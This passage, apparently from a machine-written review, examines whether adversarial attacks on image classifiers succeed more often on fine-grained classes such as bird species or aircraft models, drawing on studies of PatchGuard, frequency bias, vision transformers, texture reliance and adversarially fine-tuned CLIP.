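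In two smaller tests with related classes, PatchGuard certified 94% of its correct answers on cats and dogs, and 91% on daisies, dandelions, roses, sunflowers and tulips. Both rates are about as high as the one on ImageNette. But both sets have few classes, and a tulip differs from a daisy far more than one warbler species does from another.

The figures are more informative if the true class is allowed to rank below first. In the table, an image counts as certified if no patch covering 1% of the pixels can push the true class out of the top k.

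| Places allowed | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | 55.1% | 32.2% |
| Top 2 | 65.9% | 48.3% |
| Top 3 | 71.3% | 52.2% |
| Top 5 | 77.0% | 54.8% |

Certified accuracy rises by 16.1 points if one wrong class is allowed to rank above the true class, and by only 4 more if a second is allowed. So for many images, a single wrong class prevents the guarantee. In some of these images, the true class already ranked second without an attack, but they account for at most 10.8 of the 16.1 points. For at least 5% of all test images, then, the network's answer was correct without an attack and only one wrong class prevented the guarantee. We would expect this if most classes have one other class that is especially easy to confuse with them. Xiang and colleagues did not report which wrong classes these were, so they might not be similar to the true ones.

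Masking could also be a particular problem for fine-grained classifiers. PatchGuard deletes the strongest window for each class from every image, attacked or not. This hardly matters on ImageNette, where deleting a single window of 6 × 6 positions lowered the accuracy of a 17-pixel BagNet from 95.9% to 95.8% on average. But if a network tells two albatrosses apart mainly by the beak, the deleted window may contain most of the evidence that distinguishes them.

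The ImageNet results suggest that this is rarely a serious problem there. Clean accuracy fell only from 56.5% for the undefended BagNet to 54.6%, although 13% of the classes are canines. The extra training hid the strongest region, which forced the network to use the rest of the object. This raised certified accuracy from 13.3% to 26.0% without lowering clean accuracy. Ordinary training had apparently left useful evidence unused, as it did with the albatrosses. A test on CUB-200 could show whether similar species have enough such evidence outside the strongest region.

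### Dense perturbations and the size of filters

None of these guarantees applies to dense perturbations. If the attacker can change the whole image, p is 224, and the formula gives 30 affected positions per row for a BagNet with a 17-pixel receptive field. The network has only 26 positions per row, so the attacker can alter all of its local evidence. Capping the local scores does not prevent the attack either, because the attacker can push every score slightly without coming near the cap.

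A direct test would run the same dense attack on BagNets with different receptive fields and compare the smallest perturbations that change the label. Ortega Caro, Ju and colleagues (2020) varied a related property, the size of the filters inside the network, in *Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples*. Their later version, *Translational symmetry in convolutions with localized kernels causes an implicit bias* (Caro, Ju and colleagues, 2024), covers more datasets and architectures.

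Researchers have studied the frequencies that make up a perturbation. One can describe any image as a sum of wave patterns. High-frequency waves alternate every few pixels, as in fur or gravel, while low-frequency waves change slowly across the picture, as in a clear sky. Attacks on convolutional networks tend to produce high-frequency perturbations, which look like fine noise.

They explain this with the Fourier uncertainty principle, by which a filter that covers only a few pixels must respond to a wide band of frequencies. A filter one pixel wide responds equally to all frequencies, while one as wide as the image can pick out a single slow wave. They proved for linear networks that shrinking the filters moves more of what the network learns into high frequencies. In experiments on small greyscale images with filters from 3 to 32 pixels wide, smaller filters had the same effect, and it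 was stronger in deeper networks.

Convolutional networks learned high-frequency detail partly because they apply the same small filters everywhere in the image. The researchers also trained networks with equally small filters whose weights could differ from place to place, and these learned much less of this detail.

They tested this by hiding a faint signal for each class in CIFAR-10 images, at low, medium or high frequencies, in both the training and the test set. A network that detects the signal can use it to classify nearly every image correctly. All the networks could use the low-frequency signal. The table gives the accuracy of linear networks with three hidden layers on the medium- and high-frequency signals.

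| Filters | No hidden signal | Medium frequency | High frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| As wide as the image, shared | 40.1% | 39.8% | 41.0% |
| Small, shared | 42.5% | 94.2% | 98.5% |
| Small, not shared | 42.2% | 47.4% | 54.7% |

Ordinary convolutional networks are thus unusually good at finding fine detail that predicts the class, whether or not people can see it. This fits Ilyas and colleagues' account of non-robust features and suggests one reason networks might learn them.

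The filter-size result is weaker evidence for the patch explanation, because a network with small filters can still have a large receptive field, as ResNet-50 does. The effect of depth is also the opposite of what the patch explanation would predict. Adding layers enlarges the receptive field, but it strengthened the preference for high frequencies.

### Transformers compared with convolutional networks

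Vision transformers use little convolution. Ortega Caro and colleagues compared transformers on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, which they stopped training when it reached a similar accuracy, about 80%. Adversarial perturbations against the transformers had more of their energy in low frequencies than those against the ResNet. A transformer's first step applies the same weights to every image patch, which amounts to a convolution. When the researchers gave each patch its own weights, the perturbations shifted to even lower frequencies.

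Caro and colleagues found the same order among networks trained on ImageNet. Attacks on convolutional networks produced the highest-frequency perturbations and attacks on transformers the lowest, with hybrids of the two in between. Among transformers, perturbations were lower in frequency for those that divide the image into larger squares.

None of these changes made the networks hard to attack. In the 2020 paper, a PGD attack succeeded on at least 99.7% of images for each of 18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, including fully connected networks, convolutional networks and transformers. Ortega Caro and colleagues concluded that larger filters and transformers reduce the preference for high frequencies but not the overall susceptibility to attack. The abstract of the 2024 version leaves out the point about overall susceptibility.

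The success rates cannot settle the question, because an attack this strong hides any differences between the networks. Comparing the smallest successful perturbations at equal clean accuracy would be more useful. The results do show that a network can process the whole image at once and still be easy to fool, so locality is not necessary for vulnerability to dense perturbations.

Transformers also seem to confuse similar classes when attacked. In the ImageNet audit by Ozbulak and colleagues, the two transformers gave attacked canine images another canine label about as often as the convolutional networks did. The small filters of convolutional networks therefore cannot be the main reason for these confusions.

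The frequency results might still matter for fine-grained classification if similar classes differ mostly in fine detail, such as the pattern of a feather. Ortega Caro and colleagues found much the same results on CIFAR-100 as on CIFAR-10. CIFAR-100 has groups of similar classes, but the researchers did not compare the perturbations needed within a group with those needed between groups.

### Robust networks and their use of texture

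Adversarial training also changes which features a network uses. In *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, Zhang and Zhu (2019) trained ResNet-18 networks on ordinary or attacked images from three datasets. Two of these, Caltech-256 (257 classes) and Tiny ImageNet (200 classes), had images large enough for tests with altered texture. Maps of the pixels that most affected the output were noisy for the ordinary networks but mostly followed the outlines of objects for the adversarially trained ones.

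Zhang and Zhu then repainted the test images in other styles, which destroys most of the texture but keeps the overall shape. The table gives each network's accuracy on the original images under a PGD attack, followed by its accuracy on the repainted versions of images it had classified correctly. The training limits are in steps on the 0 to 255 scale.

| Training | Caltech-256: attacked / repainted | Tiny ImageNet: attacked / repainted |
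|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0% / 16.8% | 0.01% / 7.3% |
| Ordinary, underfitted | 0% / 9.8% | 0.01% / 7.2% |
| Adversarial, limit 1 | 1.7% / 22.1% | 0.2% / 18.3% |
| Adversarial, limit 2 | 7.5% / 21.9% | 1.7% / 19.3% |
| Adversarial, limit 4 | 20.1% / 21.1% | 6.9% / 20.5% |
| Adversarial, limit 8 | 31.2% / 19.8% | 14.3% / 18.8% |

Every adversarially trained network performed better than the ordinary network when images lost their texture. Adversarially trained networks are also less accurate on clean images, so Zhang and Zhu included an ordinary network that they had deliberately undertrained to a similarly low accuracy. It did no better than the fully trained ordinary network, and much worse on Caltech-256, so low clean accuracy does not explain the difference.

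A network can become much less dependent on texture and remain almost defenceless against attack. In Zhang and Zhu's experiments on Tiny ImageNet, training with the smallest limit raised accuracy on repainted images from 7.3% to 18.3%, but accuracy under attack only reached 0.2%. On Caltech-256, increasing the limit from 1 to 8 made the networks about 18 times as accurate under attack and slightly less accurate on repainted images. These results give reason to doubt that relying on shape makes a network robust, although Zhang and Zhu suggest that it partly explains the robustness.

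In another test, Zhang and Zhu pushed the pixel values towards their extremes, which removes texture but sharpens edges. This gave a different pattern, with the more robust networks losing less accuracy. How strongly robustness is linked to shape seems to depend on the method used to remove texture.

Even a close relationship between shape use and robustness would not show which causes the other. Adversarial training makes faint patterns unreliable, because the attacker can erase or reverse them within the perturbation limit. The network then has to use features with stronger contrast, which often include an object's outline, so greater use of shape could be a by-product of robustness. One way to test this would be to train a network to use shape without attacked images, for example with the restyled images of Geirhos and colleagues, and then measure the smallest perturbation that makes it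 misclassify an image.

Outlines may also be less useful for fine-grained classes. Two warblers can have nearly the same silhouette, so a network that has lost its sensitivity to faint markings might be more stable but unable to tell the birds apart. Neither Caltech-256 nor Tiny ImageNet tests this, because most of their classes are broad.

### Patches that mislead more than one network

The experiments so far compare networks with different degrees of locality. In *Patch Shortcuts*, Rosenzweig, Sicking and colleagues (2021) asked whether a BagNet's weaknesses also appear in a network that can use the whole image. They trained a 17-pixel BagNet and a ResNet-50 to decide whether street scenes from a driving dataset contained a car. Both were about 97% accurate.

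The dataset labels the object at every pixel, so Rosenzweig and colleagues could find misleading patches automatically. They looked for patches that scored in the top 1% for "car" but contained no part of a car. Many came from buildings, vegetation or rubbish, and the examples include dustbins and a kerb. They copied each patch, without changing its pixels, to 198 positions in the picture it came from.

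Among pictures without a car, the share that the BagNet labelled "car" rose from 37% to 65%. For ResNet-50, which was not used to choose the patches, the share rose from 10% to 20%. Both starting rates are high because the researchers selected pictures that already contained a misleading patch. The effect was much smaller with randomly chosen patches, and with the original patches after the researchers shuffled their pixels or replaced them with their average colour. The effect therefore came mainly from what the patches showed, although the edges of the pasted squares contributed a little.

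So a network with a large receptive field can share specific patch-level weaknesses with one whose receptive field is only 17 pixels wide. This supports the earlier finding that ordinary networks use many of the same regions as BagNets. But the patches' effect on ResNet-50 also depended on their position. They misled it most often in the lower part of the picture, where cars usually appear, and hardly ever above street level, so it did not use them as purely local evidence.

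The networks learned from the same photographs, so the weakness may come from the data, for instance if dustbins and kerbs often appear near parked cars. The patches are also visible pieces of real scenes, not optimized to cause errors, so they are a much weaker test than a deliberate attack. And mistaking a dustbin for part of a car is more like BagNet confusing a cucumber with an apple than like confusing two similar car models.

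## Results on robustly trained and vision-language models

Most comparisons between similar and dissimilar classes so far have used convolutional networks, many without any defence. Studies from 2025 and 2026 cover networks trained without labels, fine-tuned transformers, and models that match images with text. These studies mostly address other questions, but they report enough results by dataset to check whether fine-grained sets lose more accuracy under attack than broad ones.

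### Undefended networks leave little to compare

A gap between datasets can only appear if the networks keep some accuracy under attack. In *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy (2025) attacked eight ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet, one trained with labels and seven trained on images alone. Their clean accuracy ranged from 68.9% to 76.1%. A 40-step PGD attack that could change each pixel value by at most 1/255 of its range reduced accuracy to between 0.1% and 1.2%. The Carlini-Wagner attack reduced it to at most 0.2%.

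With a limit of a quarter of a step, the same PGD attack left between 26% and 43%, enough to show differences between the networks. Çağatan and colleagues also attacked CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with FGSM at this smaller limit. They first kept the pretrained networks fixed and trained only a new final classifier for each dataset. The eight networks then lost between 53% and 79% of their accuracy on CIFAR-10 and between 67% and 86% on CIFAR-100. Every network lost a larger share on CIFAR-100, which has groups of similar classes but also ten times as many classes.

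ImageNet is an exception to this pattern. Seven of the eight networks lost a smaller share of their accuracy on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, even though ImageNet has 1,000 classes, including many dog breeds. All eight had been pretrained on ImageNet, and CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels wide. Either difference may affect the loss more than class similarity does.

The CIFAR gap also became less consistent across networks when the researchers fine-tuned the whole network. Five networks still lost a larger share on CIFAR-100, two lost a smaller share, and one lost about the same on both. FGSM takes a single step, so these figures probably overstate how robust the networks are.

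Çağatan and colleagues also measured the distances between CIFAR-10 classes in each network's feature space, relative to the spread within a class. These distances did not explain which networks were more robust. This is some evidence that closeness in feature space is not a sufficient explanation for vulnerability. However, the study compared networks on the same classes, and networks can differ in how much their features change when pixels change, which would hide an effect of distance.

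### Fine-tuning on birds and dogs

Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned a vision transformer on CUB-200, Stanford Dogs and three broader datasets. The model had been pretrained on ImageNet-21k, which has 14 million images in 21,843 classes. They fine-tuned it in seven ways, from updating every weight to training only the final classifier, and never trained on attacked images. During fine-tuning, they repeatedly tested the network with 15 steps of PGD at a limit of 1/255.

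On Caltech-256, a set of 256 varied object classes, four of the methods reached about 90% clean accuracy within 1,000 training steps. Accuracy under attack peaked at about 25% near step 400 and fell to about 10% by the end, so the final network was more accurate on clean images but less robust than it had been near step 400.

To compare datasets, Li and colleagues plotted each saved version of a network by its clean accuracy and its accuracy under attack. They kept the versions that no other version beat on both, and measured the area under the curve through them. A network with 90% clean accuracy and 25% accuracy under attack would have an area of about 0.23. The averages here are over the seven fine-tuning methods.

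| Dataset | Classes | Average area | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech-256 | 256 | 0.27 | 0.21 / 0.34 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 0.12 | 0.06 / 0.21 |
| CUB-200 | 200 | 0.11 | 0.07 / 0.15 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 0.06 | 0.03 / 0.10 |
| Stanford Dogs | 120 | 0.06 | 0.02 / 0.09 |

Caltech-256 is the most useful comparison for the two fine-grained sets because all three contain ordinary photographs and more than a hundred classes. With every fine-tuning method, the area for CUB-200 was at most about half that for Caltech-256, and the area for Stanford Dogs was even lower. Stanford Dogs has fewer than half as many classes as Caltech-256, so the number of classes cannot explain its low score. These results fit the claim that attacks succeed more often on fine-grained classes, although the area also depends on clean accuracy.

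CIFAR-10 does not fit the pattern, since its ten broad classes scored no better than 200 bird species. Low resolution is a plausible reason. The transformer takes images 224 pixels wide, so a CIFAR picture has to be enlarged sevenfold in each direction. If the attack changes the enlarged version, the attacker controls 49 pixels for every original one.

Li and colleagues suggest that similar species force the network to learn finer details and so rely more on fragile features. They add that all the birds belong to the broad "bird" category of the pretraining data. However, they also note that ImageNet-21k includes bird species and dog breeds, so pretraining probably already covered many of these distinctions. Robustness also fell sharply on Caltech-256, as it did on the birds and dogs, when clean accuracy approached its final level, so the sharp fall is not specific to similar classes.

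They support their explanation with a simple model in which a classifier adds up d weak features. Each has an average of +η or −η, depending on the class, and a standard deviation of 1. For 99% accuracy, an equal-weight sum needs

η ≥ 2.33 / √d.

With 100 features, η must be at least 0.23, while with 10,000 features 0.023 is enough. An attacker who can shift every feature by η cancels the evidence, so a classifier that relies on many weak features is more fragile. Li and colleagues treat a harder task as one with a larger d, the number of features. But two warblers presumably differ in fewer features than a warbler and a truck, which would make d smaller for fine-grained classes and each remaining feature stronger. The formula therefore does not show that similar classes cause a classifier to rely on many weak features.

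### How CLIP uses text labels

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, has no fixed list of classes. It contains one network that turns an image into a feature vector and another that does the same for text. To classify a photograph, it compares the image's vector with the vectors for phrases such as "This is a photo of a Siamese cat" and chooses the closest. This is called zero-shot classification because CLIP needs no training images for those classes.

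Closeness here means cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two vectors. Scale the image vector to length 1 and call it u, and do the same for the label of the true class, a, and the label of a rival, b. The margin is then

u · (a − b).

Labels for two versions of the same airliner probably have very similar vectors, so a − b is short. This shrinks the margin and its gradient by the same factor, as nearly equal class weights do in a BagNet, so the length of a − b cancels in their ratio. Similar label vectors therefore do not by themselves make CLIP easier to attack. The direction of a − b can still make an attack easier, because the image features may have only a small component along it or may be easy to shift along it.

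Undefended CLIP is also vulnerable. In *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested it on 15 datasets with AutoAttack at a limit of 1/255. Its accuracy fell to zero on ten of them, including Stanford Cars, FGVC Aircraft, a flower dataset, a pet-breed dataset, ImageNet and CIFAR-100. The tests with rearranged pieces suggested that caption training helps transformers use the arrangement of an object's parts, but it evidently does not protect CLIP from dense perturbations.

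Adversarial fine-tuning produces versions of CLIP that can be compared with the original. TeCoA, from 2023, perturbs each ImageNet training image to make CLIP choose the wrong label, then adjusts the image network so that the perturbed image matches the right label, while keeping the text network fixed. FARE, from 2024, uses no labels. It trains the image network to give a perturbed image nearly the same features that the original CLIP gave the clean one.

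### Accuracy retained on 15 datasets

Dong and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet with TeCoA, FARE and their own hierarchical method, then tested each version on all 15 datasets. Each cell in the table gives clean accuracy, accuracy under AutoAttack at 1/255, and the second as a share of the first.

| Dataset (classes) | TeCoA | FARE | Hierarchical method |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Broad** | | | |
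| ImageNet (1,000) | 58.7 / 39.1 (67%) | 57.9 / 28.6 (49%) | 61.2 / 44.6 (73%) |
| Caltech-256 (256) | 73.5 / 58.1 (79%) | 79.1 / 57.9 (73%) | 81.3 / 62.3 (77%) |
| Caltech-101 (101) | 79.2 / 67.8 (86%) | 85.4 / 68.5 (80%) | 86.8 / 72.0 (83%) |
| CIFAR-100 (100) | 46.3 / 32.6 (70%) | 60.8 / 37.7 (62%) | 62.8 / 39.5 (63%) |
| CIFAR-10 (10) | 75.9 / 58.2 (77%) | 85.5 / 63.7 (75%) | 86.5 / 66.0 (76%) |
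| STL-10 (10) | 92.2 / 82.1 (89%) | 94.8 / 83.8 (88%) | 96.5 / 85.6 (89%) |
| **Fine-grained** | | | |
| Stanford Cars (196) | 26.6 / 12.2 (46%) | 45.1 / 16.9 (38%) | 48.1 / 19.8 (41%) |
| FGVC Aircraft (100) | 12.2 / 5.0 (41%) | 16.2 / 3.9 (24%) | 17.4 / 7.9 (45%) |
| Oxford Pets (37) | 79.4 / 61.7 (78%) | 84.6 / 56.2 (66%) | 85.6 / 66.6 (78%) |
| Flowers (102) | 45.2 / 27.9 (62%) | 58.7 / 29.5 (50%) | 60.3 / 35.4 (59%) |
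| Food (101) | 47.3 / 26.3 (56%) | 67.0 / 31.3 (47%) | 70.3 / 33.2 (47%) |
| **Other** | | | |
| Scenes (397) | 48.7 / 30.4 (62%) | 54.1 / 25.1 (46%) | 55.8 / 32.4 (58%) |
| Textures (47) | 31.7 / 21.6 (68%) | 36.2 / 23.2 (64%) | 38.3 / 24.1 (63%) |
| Satellite images (10) | 25.3 / 15.7 (62%) | 24.8 / 9.6 (38%) | 30.4 / 16.5 (54%) |
| Tissue samples (2) | 47.2 / 25.8 (55%) | 44.9 / 21.9 (49%) | 50.9 / 35.2 (69%) |

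With TeCoA, the fine-grained sets retained 56% of clean accuracy on average, and the broad sets retained 78%. The figures were 45% and 71% with FARE, and 54% and 77% with the hierarchical method. The gap was thus 22 to 26 points across the three methods. Because each share is relative to clean accuracy, the gap does not come from counting ordinary mistakes as successful attacks.

Cars and Aircraft account for much of the gap. Pets, with its 37 breeds of cat and dog, is as clearly fine-grained as Cars, yet it retained as much as CIFAR-10 under two of the three methods. The fine-grained sets therefore differ widely from one another, which the averages don't show.

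The results above are for a perturbation of 1/255. Under a 20-step PGD attack, the hierarchical method's average accuracy across the 15 datasets dropped from 44% at 1/255 to 10% at 4/255. At the common limit of 8/255, these networks' accuracy would probably fall close to zero.

### What else differs between the datasets

Cars and Aircraft differ from the broad datasets in more than granularity. The number of classes can't explain much, because Caltech-256 has more classes than either and retained far more accuracy. Differences in clean accuracy are a more serious confound. A network that is right only 17% of the time on aircraft probably has small margins even on the images it gets right, so attacks overturn those answers easily.

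One way to control for this is to compare datasets with similar clean accuracy. With the hierarchical method, the network was about 86% accurate on Pets, CIFAR-10 and Caltech-101, and it retained 78%, 76% and 83%, respectively. It retained slightly less on Flowers, where clean accuracy was 60%, than on CIFAR-100, where it was 63%. These comparisons show little or no penalty for having similar classes.

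Other pairs do show a gap. Food had higher clean accuracy than CIFAR-100 but retained less (47% versus 63%). Textures had lower clean accuracy than Cars but retained more (63% versus 41%). Clean accuracy therefore doesn't explain the whole gap, although each of these pairs also differs in other ways.

The datasets also differ in how closely they match the images used for fine-tuning. ImageNet includes many dog breeds, so adversarial fine-tuning on it trains the network to resist attacks on many of the distinctions that Pets requires. ImageNet has classes such as "sports car" and "airliner" but does not divide them into makes and models.

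Undefended CLIP had similar clean accuracy on Pets (87%), Caltech-101 (87%) and CIFAR-10 (89%). Under PGD at 1/255, its accuracy fell to 4% on Pets, 22% on Caltech-101 and 11% on CIFAR-10. After TeCoA, the model kept about the same share of its clean accuracy on Pets as on CIFAR-10, and the share for Pets was much closer to that for Caltech-101. CLIP seems to have been more fragile on the pet breeds at first and to have gained more on them from training on attacked ImageNet images. To test whether this is because ImageNet contains matching breeds, researchers could leave dogs and cats out of the fine-tuning data and measure accuracy on Pets again.

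Resolution has the opposite effect. Dong and colleagues resized every image to 224 pixels, but the CIFAR pictures still had much less detail than the photographs of cars or flowers. If the lack of detail made CIFAR easier to attack, as the fine-tuning results suggest, then with images of equal quality the gap between fine-grained and broad datasets would be larger than the averages indicate.

### Training on superclasses

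The hierarchical method of Dong and colleagues teaches CLIP broader categories, which they call superclasses, along with the original classes. For ImageNet, the superclasses come from WordNet, so a wolf is also a canine, a mammal and an animal. Each level gets its own text label.

No single photograph shows a general category such as "canine", so the method represents a superclass by averaging the features of the training images in each class and then averaging those class averages. During training, it looks for one perturbation that raises the loss at every level at once. The levels are weighted from 1 for the original class down to 1/6 for the fifth level above it. The network then learns to match the perturbed images with the correct labels at all levels.

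The features lie in a hyperbolic ball, where distances grow rapidly towards the edge. If the ball has radius 1, a point halfway to the edge is 1.1 from the centre, a point 90% of the way is 2.9 from it, and a point 99% of the way is 5.3 from it. General categories belong near the centre and specific ones near the edge. Dong and colleagues prove that the largest possible margin between classes grows without limit near the edge. But these margins are distances between features, so a larger margin helps only if pixel changes don't shift the features proportionally more.

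They separated the effect of superclasses from the effect of the geometry. The table lists clean accuracy and then accuracy under AutoAttack, each averaged over the 15 datasets.

| Training | Original classes | Superclasses |
|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 52.6% / 37.6% | 61.8% / 47.2% |
| Superclasses added, ordinary geometry | 53.2% / 38.2% | 68.3% / 55.4% |
| Full hierarchical method | 62.1% / 42.7% | 71.7% / 57.1% |

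Adding superclasses in ordinary geometry raised accuracy under attack by 8 points on the superclasses but by only half a point on the original classes. Learning to recognize canines reliably did little to help the model tell one kind of canine from another under attack. The full method improved accuracy on both sets of classes, but it also added other training terms and adjusted part of the text network, so the table does not show that hyperbolic geometry alone produced the gain.

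These figures also allow a comparison between original classes and broader superclasses using the same images and network. With TeCoA, the attack overturned 29% of the correct answers on the original classes and 24% on the superclasses. With the full method, it overturned 31% and 20%. The finer task was more fragile both times, but the gap was smaller than the 22 to 26 points between the fine-grained and broad datasets. However, moving up one level changes the granularity only modestly. CLIP also compares the image with new text labels at that level, which is not quite the same as merging the labels of one classifier.

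Dong and colleagues report a mean gain of 6.4% over FARE, which is the difference in percentage points between average accuracies of 44.3% and 37.9% under PGD. Under AutoAttack, the difference is 5.5 points. The largest gains under PGD were 18 points on ImageNet and 14 on the tissue samples. Dong and colleagues fine-tuned with ImageNet's labels, which FARE ignores, so FARE is at a disadvantage on that dataset. Without ImageNet, the average gain is 5.6 points.

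Under PGD, the fine-grained sets gained 5.7 points on average, while the five broad sets other than ImageNet gained 3.8. The fine-grained gains ranged from 2.8 on Food to 11.3 on Pets, so these results don't show that hierarchy corrects a weakness specific to similar classes. The basic hierarchical method beat the strongest earlier method in the study, a 2025 one from some of the same researchers, by only about half a point. A version with five different hierarchies gained another point.

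The researchers also applied their training to BLIP, which can describe images in sentences. Its score for agreement with human captions fell from 101.0 to 62.5 under attack, compared with 98.1 to 58.7 for FARE. A caption can lose points for naming the wrong object or for leaving something out, so these scores do not measure how often the model confused one species or breed with another.

### Gaps between individual ImageNet classes

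Results for individual classes could show whether a robust network is still weakest on dog breeds and similar birds. Amerehi and Healy (2025), in *Narrowing Class-Wise Robustness Gaps in Adversarial Training*, measured how much error rates vary across ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on attacked images for ten epochs and tested it with 40-step PGD at a perturbation limit of 0.03 (about 7.7/255). They also tried a second version that had to predict both an image's class and whether it had been attacked.

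| Training | Clean error: average (spread) | Error under attack: average (spread) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 20.9% (15.7) | 94.1% (4.7) |
| Adversarial | 32.2% (17.8) | 70.3% (15.8) |
| Adversarial with extra labels | 26.7% (16.8) | 32.7% (15.3) |

The spread is the standard deviation across classes, in percentage points. It was small for the ordinary network under attack because the network failed on nearly every class. The adversarially trained network showed large differences between classes, as expected once accuracy is no longer near zero. With 50 test images per class, chance alone would produce a spread of about 6 points, so most of the 15.8-point spread reflects real differences.

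The differences under attack were no larger than those on clean images. The attack may mostly have preserved an existing ranking of classes by difficulty. Amerehi and Healy do not identify the weakest classes, so the differences could come from similar breeds, objects that vary greatly in appearance, or ambiguous labels. Sorting the errors by WordNet group, as Ozbulak and colleagues did for undefended networks, would help separate these possibilities.

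The attack also looks weak. The ordinary network kept 5.9% accuracy at a limit of 7.7 steps, about twenty times the 0.3% that the label-trained ResNet-50 tested by Çağatan and colleagues kept at a limit of one step. Both attacks used PGD with 40 iterations. The two networks came from different training runs, but the larger limit should still have left less accuracy.

The result for the extra labels is even harder to accept without a stronger test. Accuracy under attack rose from 29.7% to 67.3%, only 6 points below clean accuracy. The ResNet-50 that Li, Liu and colleagues trained on attacked images kept 12.6% accuracy at 8/255 under AutoAttack. PGD may have altered the extra outputs, which record whether an image had been attacked, instead of changing the class. If so, the class differences in the last row would partly reflect gradient masking.
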